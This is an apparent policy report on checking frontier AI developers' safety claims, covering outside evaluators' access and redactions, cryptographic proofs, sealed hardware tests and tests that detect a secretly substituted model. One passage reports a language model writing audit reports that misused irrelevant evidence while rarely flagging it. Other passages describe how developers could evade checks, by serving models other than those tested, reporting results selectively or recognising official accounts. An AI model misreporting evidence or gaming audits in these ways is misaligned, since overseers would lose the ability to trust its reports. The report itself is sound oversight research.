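Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a report that METR published three weeks after this announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other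 developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how the redactions affected their work. When evidence is redacted, readers have to rely on the assessor's judgement, and so on its independence. The assessment can still have value, as a financial auditor's opinion does when it is published without the client's ledgers.

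OpenAI can request a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings first. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored the company's own rules, because the company could release a model before the public learned of the finding. Сизов's account of METR's terms at Anthropic mentions redactions but no right to delay publication.

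Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's reports. Transluce also has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. This restriction works like a veto for those models, which are also the ones for which inside access is most useful, since customers can't test them. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company.

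Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and that Anthropic said, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, but he thinks Goodfire's task at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

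Transluce's six weeks of access are too short for AAL-2, although its staff will see reasoning text, many transcripts and internal safety documents. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2 and has some of the continuity of AAL-3. But METR's access is modelled on that of the company's risk teams, while AAL-3 auditors can examine any system, process or decision.

### Capture, leaks and a shortage of inspectors

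In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

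METR's reports suggest that it wasn't only trying to please Anthropic. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold, and it told readers that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews, and outsiders can't check that evidence. A second team without METR's ties could read the same material and report whether it agreed. Brundage and colleagues want several independent teams at AAL-4. They also want waiting periods, from AAL-2 onwards, for people who move between companies and auditors, though these would leave fewer qualified people available.

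Leaks are a more practical worry. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Anthropic issues laptops to METR's team, and OpenAI provides devices on site, so a thief who broke into an evaluator's own network would find less. But evaluators can still remember what they saw, and because METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company has reason to worry that its methods will reach the other. Companies in merger talks often use separate teams, so that people who have seen one side's secrets take no part in decisions where they could use them. METR could also separate its teams if it had enough staff.

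Skilled inspectors may be harder to find than money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough for dozens of AAL-2 audits at the estimated price. The EU expected its rules for systemic-risk models to cover 5 to 15 companies. Placing a team of six in each would take 30 to 90 inspectors, but the EU's AI Office had only about 40 people working on AI safety. Many of the best candidates work for the developers, which can pay more than a nonprofit or a government can.

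Inspectors can use AI to read logs that no human team has time for, but they have to check its work. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, with different kinds of evidence. In one version, Yoo deliberately supplied evidence about a model's internal activity that belonged to a different case. In 39 of the 60 reports, human reviewers rated the conclusions as largely correct but found serious misuse of the irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model was small and old by current standards, so a newer, larger one might do much better. But those reports had plausible conclusions and plenty of citations, so an official would have had to check the citations to find the problem.

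### Access that the company can withdraw

Better hiring and security don't answer the objection that the company can end the arrangement. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Revoking it would embarrass Anthropic, because METR could say so publicly and people would ask what the company had to hide. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But neither the pledge nor the bad publicity would protect the inspectors' access if they were about to find something worse for the company than the embarrassment of sending them away.

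Government institutes have the same problem when they test models by agreement. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute faced losing access to both companies' new models. It has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though a setup error gave it some extra starting access.

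A test like this is much better evidence than a developer's own score, because officials choose the task and see the result. It could show directly that Tarnfield-2 was more dangerous than Tarnfield claimed in its filing. It wouldn't show whether Tarnfield knew this when it signed the filing, and a company that agrees to let officials test a model has not necessarily agreed to hand over its logs.

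A law could make the access compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on inspection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would give officials a strong bargaining position, because a developer that refused to show them something might not get approval. It would not help much with models a company never releases. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

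Amodei proposed a law of this kind in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require evaluators inside frontier labs, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would gain commercially if its rivals had to accept inspectors too. But the law would also end Anthropic's power to remove its own inspectors, and that power is the main weakness of the voluntary arrangement.

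None of this is close to taking effect. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it were enacted in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

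## Proving a claim without handing over the model

Developers resist inspections partly because an inspector might leak their secrets, but inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test loses its value. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. An authority that wants to test Tarnfield-2 therefore has to either obtain the weights, which Tarnfield will object to, or show Tarnfield the questions, which the authority itself will object to.

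Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, argue that neither publishing everything nor hiring an outside auditor works well, because publishing gives away trade secrets and the two sides rarely agree on an auditor with enough expertise and security. They propose using cryptography to prove a particular statement about secret files without revealing anything else about them. Once published, such a proof also can't be taken back, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

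Suppose Tarnfield-2 solved 52 of the 200 tasks (26%) in its cyberattack test, and Tarnfield's danger threshold is 40%. The company wants to convince an authority that the score is real.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, which a company publishes now so that others can detect later changes to the file. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a string of, typically, 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Tarnfield could use commitments as follows:

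1. Before the test, it computes fingerprints of the weights, the 200 tasks and the scoring program, and sends them to the authority.
2. It runs the test and sends fingerprints of the transcripts and the results.
3. Months later, an auditor computes the fingerprints of the files on Tarnfield's computers and compares them with the ones the authority holds.

If Tarnfield has swapped in easier tasks or edited a transcript, the fingerprints won't match. The auditor will also know if Tarnfield has deleted a transcript, which sampling the remaining records wouldn't reveal.

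A plain fingerprint doesn't hide a file whose contents somebody can guess. A test with 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores, so a rival could compute the fingerprint for each possible result and look for a match. Tarnfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint and revealing the number only to the auditor.

Commitments take little computing. If Tarnfield-2 has 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up 800 gigabytes, and a computer that processes one gigabyte a second can fingerprint them in about 13 minutes. But the commitments show only that the files haven't changed since the commitments were made, not that Tarnfield ran the test or that these weights produced the score. To check those claims, the auditor has to read the transcripts or repeat the test, which requires the access Tarnfield wanted to avoid giving.

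### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores. In Tarnfield's case, the proof would show that a model whose weights match the published fingerprint, given these 200 tasks, produces answers that the scoring program marks at 26%. The authority would see the fingerprint, the tasks and the score, but not the weights.

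To make a proof, a developer breaks the model's calculation into small steps and writes each one as an equation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues express whole-number division, for instance, as

a = b × c + r, where 0 ≤ r < c.

A developer can prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, ignoring the remainder, by supplying the remainder of 2, which lets the checker confirm that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. A language model needs billions of such steps. Checking them one by one would take at least as long as running the model, and would reveal the weights. The developer instead combines the equations into polynomials and commits to them, and the checker requests their values at random points. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a few points, so a developer that has falsified even one step will almost certainly fail to give consistent values. Random masking stops the values from revealing anything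 about the weights.

In the system that South and colleagues built, Tarnfield would:

1. convert the model into a list of equations, which produces a large proving key for Tarnfield and a small verification key for everyone else;
2. run the test in the normal way and save the inputs and outputs;
3. generate a proof for each output, which includes the fingerprint of the weights;
4. combine these into a single statement about the score.

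The simplest way to do the last step is to bundle the proofs together, but this reveals the model's outputs, which in a cyberattack test might include working attack code. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that reveals only the final score. It takes more computing, and someone has to check that the scoring program does what Tarnfield says.

The authority has to trust the mathematics, the software that makes and checks the proofs, and the translation of the test into equations, but it doesn't have to trust an inspector or a chip manufacturer. Some versions also rely on secret random numbers that somebody must destroy after a one-time setup. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use an existing setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one was honest.

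Both 2024 systems hide the weights but reveal the model's general architecture. Developers may object, since Anthropic can already require METR to remove details of model architecture from its reports.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

The early proofs were far too slow for commercial language models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and each proof took 2,781 seconds. Each token needs its own proof, so proving a 100-token reply would take more than three days unless several machines shared the work.

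Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with small image classifiers and recommendation systems, for which audits were already cheap. They proved where a model ranked a particular film to within five percentage points for $0.42, and to within one point for $10.59. Their method can also prove that a developer trained a model on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measures the cost of this kind of proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

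As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that handles a model with 400 billion. These are some of the published proving times for language models:

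| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

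The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about six milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights along that path, so the method suits a company that is willing to reveal some of its weights.

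*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival to FlashProve and compares the two. FlashProve runs on a single H100 chip, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it much easier to prove than a model that uses all of them. The overhead is still 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

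That is practical for a test, which a company runs once, even if it is too much for every customer's request. If each of Tarnfield's 200 tasks produced 50,000 tokens, a single chip working at FlashProve's speed would need about 25 hours. The harder problem is that FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens, less than two pages, and a model trying to break into a network has to keep track of much more than that. By default, each proof also checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the window. Anthropic offers an option that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

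Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens. Unlike FlashProve, it also checks the random choices a model makes between likely tokens and whether somebody cut the reply short. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to prove replies as companies serve them, with random choices, without revealing the weights. The results so far are partial, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

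FlashProve and Sable also prove a slightly different model from the one that customers normally use. Ordinary chips round their arithmetic in ways that vary from run to run, but a proof needs the same result every time, so both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The most likely next token differs from the 16-bit original's at 7% to 9% of positions in FlashProve's version, and at about 14% in Sable's version of Qwen2.5. The effect on test scores seems to be small. Solberg found that converting two newer Qwen models changed their results on standard knowledge and maths tests by less than two percentage points. A difference of that size wouldn't matter if Tarnfield-2 scored 26% against a threshold of 40%, but it might if the score were 39%.

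The score on a cyberattack test also depends on how the simulated network responds to Tarnfield-2's commands. South and colleagues noticed a similar problem with coding tests, where a full proof would have to cover running the model's code as well as generating it. Unless the proof covers the simulated network too, the authority has to take Tarnfield's word that the network responded properly.

### Attested hardware

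Attested hardware avoids most of the work of a mathematical proof by relying on a chip manufacturer. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature. The chip can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory it encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip then signs a record of which program it ran.

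Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a secret model with secret questions on such a chip. For Tarnfield's cyberattack test, it would work like this:

1. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key, and issues a signed record of the key and its software.
2. Tarnfield and the authority each check the record against the software they expect. If it matches, Tarnfield sends in its encrypted weights, and the authority sends in its encrypted tasks and scoring program.
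3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the score to fingerprints of the weights, the tasks and the scoring program, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The authority keeps the tasks hidden from Tarnfield and never sees the weights. This is an important advantage over a zero-knowledge proof, because the developer has to produce that proof itself and needs the tasks to do so.

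The signed statement can also be useful after the test. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate design, the computer that serves the model reports the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, so a customer can link the model to its certified score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, which made it about 100 times slower. It cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an AI chip without an enclave. Switching to ordinary processors raised the cost 21.7 times, and sealing them in an enclave roughly doubled it again. They thought the overhead could fall to as little as five times on suitable AI chips.

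Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single H100 AI chip. They used questions that no model had processed before, drawn from the AILuminate safety benchmark and covering subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's safety institute, an earlier version of the system had tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of data.

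Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, the chip's manufacturer, rather than their own test. They say the main bottleneck is now people, who have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. They don't report the model's scores.

The code review is necessary because a sealed machine can still run a program that copies the secrets out. Each side therefore has to approve the other's code, although that code may contain secrets too. To protect those secrets, each side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the trial, so AVERI, the auditing institute that took part, accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code.

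AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intended. In an ideal sealed test, cheating would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to conspire. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the record of the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge this and say future work will revisit it. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test on a commercial model, but weaker evidence that an authority that distrusted Google could rely on the result.

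Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these chips' protections, so a signed result is only as reliable as the chip's security at the time. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers. Faking a result would then require defeating the protections on all of them, but a flaw in any one could expose the model's weights and the test questions.

A larger model would need many sealed chips working together, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next milestone. So far, then, zero-knowledge proofs have been publicly tested on much larger models than attested hardware has. But the hardware is better suited to long tests because it runs the model at close to normal speed. With enough memory, the same enclave could also run the simulated network for the cyberattack test.

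### Proving a random share of the answers

A company that serves billions of requests a day can't prove every answer, so South and colleagues proposed letting users challenge it to prove selected answers after it has given them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a system for catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

Tarnfield would first publish a commitment to the full-precision version of Tarnfield-2. For every answer, it would record the model's scores for the possible next tokens and send the user a fingerprint of this record. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer would send requests and ask for proof immediately after each answer. Tarnfield would then have to run the committed model on the same sequence of tokens and prove how far its scores were from the recorded ones.

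The scores never match exactly because of rounding, but a different model produces much larger differences. Guo and colleagues counted how often more than a tenth of the probability had shifted between tokens. This happened at 0.017% of steps with a genuine copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 1.7% with a more compressed copy, and 11% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

A single answer may not reveal the cheating, so the auditor needs many. Suppose the company cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the answers affected. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is

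log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

Replacing the whole model is easier to detect than compressing it. In experiments, the test caught at least 42% of the answers from a substitute model, and at that rate about 70 audits would be enough. Guo and colleagues propose a daily scheme in which the auditor checks about 3,000 answers and allows up to three suspicious ones. A cheating company would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day, and almost no chance of passing every day for a month. They put the chance of wrongly failing an honest company at less than one in ten million a day. That figure relies on a statistical estimate of very rare errors, because they tested only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms.

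Keeping the records slowed the servers by 1% or less. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but so few answers are audited that the total added computation is small. Guo and colleagues say that their method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype generated its proofs in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor. Mathematical proofs could replace the enclave, though each audit would probably take more computation.

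The method depends on three assumptions about the company that suit a customer better than a regulator. The first is that the company cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it cheated on only 0.01%, the auditor would need about three million audits instead of 3,000. The second is that the company can't recognise the auditor, so officials couldn't use test accounts that the company had created for them, as officials in China do. The third is that the company cheats to save or make money, because Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that raises its computing costs. This is true of a company that compresses its model to save on chips, but one that wants to hide a dangerous model from the government may be willing to pay extra.

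### A valid proof of a bad test

A proof can show that Tarnfield-2 scored 26% on these 200 tasks, but not that the tasks were hard enough or that the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. With only one attempt at each task and no hacking tools, the model might score 26%, while a skilled team with better tools might get it to 45%, above the threshold. The proof of the lower score would still be valid. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

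Tarnfield could also leave out unfavourable results. If it ran the test five times, as in the earlier example, and proved only the lowest score, the proof would still be valid. Companies have already reported ordinary benchmark results selectively. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result.

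Commitments would help if companies had to register every test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials. An authority that received five registrations and one result would ask about the other four. But cryptography can't stop Tarnfield from running unregistered tests on its own computers, then registering only the one it expects to go well. Someone would still need outside-the-box access, which cryptography was meant to make less necessary, to find the unregistered tests. They would have to talk to staff, read internal logs or account for the company's computing power.

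A sealed test is less vulnerable to these problems if the authority chooses the questions. Tarnfield can't pick easy tasks or rehearse for ones it has never seen, and the authority decides how many times to run the test. But whoever sets up the enclave can switch it off, so the authority should set it up itself or treat an unfinished test as a warning sign.

Sealing the test also makes it harder to run well. Skilled testers read a model's failed attempts to see why it got stuck, then change their instructions or tools, which they can't do if they receive only a score. The enclave could also release the transcripts, as happened in the Gemini test, where AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. But each extra output reveals more about the model, and the developer has to agree to release it. A sealed test therefore works best for a fixed set of questions with clear answers, such as the harmful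 requests behind Tarnfield's refusal claim. A cyberattack test needs more improvisation, and a team with access like METR's at Anthropic would probably do it better.

### Would regulators accept a proof?

The EU, China and the American states have published no procedure for accepting a zero-knowledge proof or an attested result in place of a filing or an inspection. The authenticity entry in the EU's Model Documentation Form comes closest to asking for a commitment. If Tarnfield entered a fingerprint of its weights there rather than a web address, and the AI Office later demanded the weights, inspectors could check that the files they received matched the fingerprint.

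The EU's rules also leave room for a sealed test, because the Commission decides the technical means of access when it evaluates a model. When the Commission orders a developer to switch off its logging, inspectors have to trust the developer to obey. If the model ran in an enclave, they could check the software before sending the questions.

In California, Tarnfield could attach a proof to its transparency report. SB 53 wouldn't require the state to check the proof or reward the company for it, so Tarnfield would have little reason to pay for one unless customers or insurers asked for it. Illinois requires independent audits, and an auditor there might use a proof as supporting evidence.

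In China, a sealed test would keep officials' questions secret from the company and could show officials the model's direct output, which a test account doesn't. But the systems in both sealed-test experiments came from American companies, and Chinese officials might not trust an American manufacturer's signature. American officials would probably have similar doubts about a Chinese chip.

Anyone can check zero-knowledge proofs without trusting a manufacturer, which could make them especially useful between rival governments. Anthropic suggests they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, if governments agree on such limits.

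## Is the model that was tested the model people use?

Tarnfield's first claim is that it serves the public the same model it tested. If this is false, the cyberattack score and refusal rate in its filing could be accurate but give an official no information about the model people use. This is the first point on which supporters of filings and supporters of direct access disagree, because nobody can tell from a document which model answers a user's request.

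The claim that the tested model is the one people use can be false without anyone lying. Developers update models, change system prompts, and compress weights by storing each number with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. They also make mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which increased the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour two days later. The company's own evaluations did not show the drop in quality that users were reporting.

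Other routing is deliberate and public. Anthropic routes risky requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as a safeguard, and expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which suspicious hacking requests to GPT-5.3-Codex go to the less capable GPT-5.2. If Tarnfield did the same, an official who ran the cyberattack test through an ordinary account might score the weaker model by mistake.

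The tested model and the one people use may also differ because of deception, which is model substitution in the strict sense. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual substitutes: a smaller model, a compressed copy, a retrained version, or a model from another company. Most of the evidence concerns resellers, which save money by serving something cheaper. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 resold services failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that appeared to be a small Chinese model, GLM-4-9B. A developer that wanted to mislead a regulator might instead test a cautious version and serve one that refuses less, because customers prefer it.

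### Comparing the service with a reference copy

A model equality test checks whether answers from the public service and answers from a reference copy, which the tester trusts to be the declared model, could plausibly have come from the same source. The tester can't just look for identical answers, because a model's wording is partly random. Even with the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies of two models across 100 questions.

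The Rank-Based Uniformity Test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, published in June 2025, works as follows:

1. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, to the public service once each.
2. The tester runs each prompt 100 times on the reference copy.
3. For every token in every answer, the tester looks up its position in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these positions, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score.
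4. For each prompt, the tester finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, and about ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of it. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the service is probably running something else. To measure this, the tester sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest, r(1) to r(n), and calculates

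ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²,

which grows as the ranks depart from even spacing. The tester rejects the claim if a value this large would arise less than 5% of the time with the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a substitute model, averaged over every share of requests diverted to it, from none to all. Chance alone would give a detection rate of about 5%.

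| Change to the model | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 4 bits | 39% | 59% | 64% |
| Compressed to 8 bits | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Hidden system prompt that undoes safeguards | 86–89% | About 89% | Not tested |

The test is good at detecting a hidden instruction to misbehave, the change that would worry a regulator most, but it is nearly useless for detecting light compression. That weakness may not matter much, because Cai and colleagues found that models compressed to 8 bits scored about the same as the originals on most standard benchmarks. They warn, however, that compression could have unintended effects on safety.

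Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. Llama 3.2 at two commercial providers failed the test in at least 96% of trials, while the same model on a different type of chip failed in no more than 9%. A competing test flagged one Mistral provider in every trial because its answers were missing a space at the start. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test flagged the provider in 21% of trials.

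### Honest differences and false accusations

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identifies models by asking them for random numbers, since models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. The test found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of services that offered the same model, which the researchers attribute to compression and software. The differences were real, but a regulator couldn't conclude from them that all those companies had lied about which model they offered.

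System prompts cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues took five small models and added only a system prompt, which was either a blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a longer customer-service prompt. In the 15 comparisons, the rank-based test reported a different model eight times, and an older equality test did so ten times. These reports are false alarms if "the model" in Tarnfield's filing means the weights, but correct if it means the finished product.

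AgentProv, which Wang and colleagues designed for agents, avoids most of these false alarms by ignoring the text. Agents act by calling tools, such as a calendar or an email program, and some services show the user only the call. The tester offers the model several tools that do the same job, gives it a task such as scheduling a meeting, and records which tool it picks. Models differ in which tools they pick because their developers trained them on different data.

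The full test uses 20 such situations, 50 times each, with the tools in random order. A model's fingerprint is the share of calls that went to each tool in each situation. The tester computes the squared distance between the service's fingerprint and the reference's, then shuffles the two sets of answers together 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. The 1,000 calls to the service cost less than a dollar.

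AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. It also told apart all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models. In the system-prompt experiment, it gave one false alarm in 15. But AgentProv's tolerance is a drawback for a regulator, because a light retraining that weakened Tarnfield-2's refusals might not change which calendars the model chooses.

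### When only some requests go elsewhere

These tests work best when the substitute model answers every request. Cai and colleagues found that an equality test did no better than chance when the substitute answered 20% of requests. AgentProv detected GPT-4o mini replacing GPT-4o when it answered 60% of requests, but not when it answered 50%. With a newer pair of OpenAI models, it detected the substitution at 70% but not at 60%.

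This is largely because AgentProv measures a squared distance. Halving the substitute's share cuts the signal to about a quarter, so the tester needs roughly four times as many answers to detect it. By the same rule, detecting a 10% share would take about 36 times as many calls as detecting a 60% share, or 36,000 instead of 1,000. That would still cost less than $40. The bigger problem is that such a large sample would also reveal small, legitimate differences between the service and the reference, so the test would again produce false accusations.

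*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this problem. The test first adjusts for settings an honest provider might have chosen, such as how much randomness to allow, and then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the declared model. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services that appeared honest. The detection rates below are for 200 requests to a service advertised as Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, with the settings an ordinary user would get.

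| Model secretly answering some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

TokenRhythm made the same allowance for honest settings in the rank-based test, which then never detected a 10% share in 200 requests. API-TAIL did much better, but it almost never detected a developer's previous version served from the developer's own platform (last row). This is the case that matters for Tarnfield, because a developer that wants to substitute a model can use its own previous version.

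If one request in 1,000 goes to another model, a test of 200 requests has only an 18% chance of including one of them. A company may also divert requests by subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI openly do, and a sample of everyday questions may then never reach the substitute model. Officials therefore have to choose prompts from the areas they care about. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) tests a method that chooses each prompt based on the answers so far. In trials with a small model, the method detected diversion after 23 to 50 requests, including when the only requests diverted were half of those about colours and numbers.

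### What a regulator would need

All these tests need either a reference copy or stored reference answers. An official in California who has only Tarnfield's filing has neither. The official could ask the chatbot questions, but would have nothing to compare the answers with.

Anyone can make a reference copy of a model with public weights, but for a closed model such as Tarnfield-2, the authority must get the weights or collect answers from the tested version. Collecting answers is much easier for a company to accept. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses stored answers to questions at the edge of what a model knows. The test identified all 155 substitutions in an experiment with 16 commercial services, and flagged none of the 16 when they were serving the right model. An outside evaluator who tested Tarnfield-2 before its release could record a few thousand answers during testing, keep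 them secret, and give them to the authority.

If the developer is under suspicion, those reference answers have to come from the test. Wang and colleagues suggest using the developer's official API as the reference, which makes sense for checking a reseller. But in checking the developer, the authority would be comparing the public service with itself. A commitment to the weights, made before the test, would help to show that the reference answers came from the test.

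An authority with an API account faces another problem, because companies don't treat all accounts alike. When OpenAI introduced rerouting, it used account-level checks, and users who verified their identity could get the stronger model back. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that the company later gave vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer risky requests. There are good reasons for these differences, but they show that a company can already give different customers different models, and it can easily recognise an official account, such as the test accounts that companies create for the CAC.

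Companies have used knowledge of regulators' methods before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the ads those searches would find.

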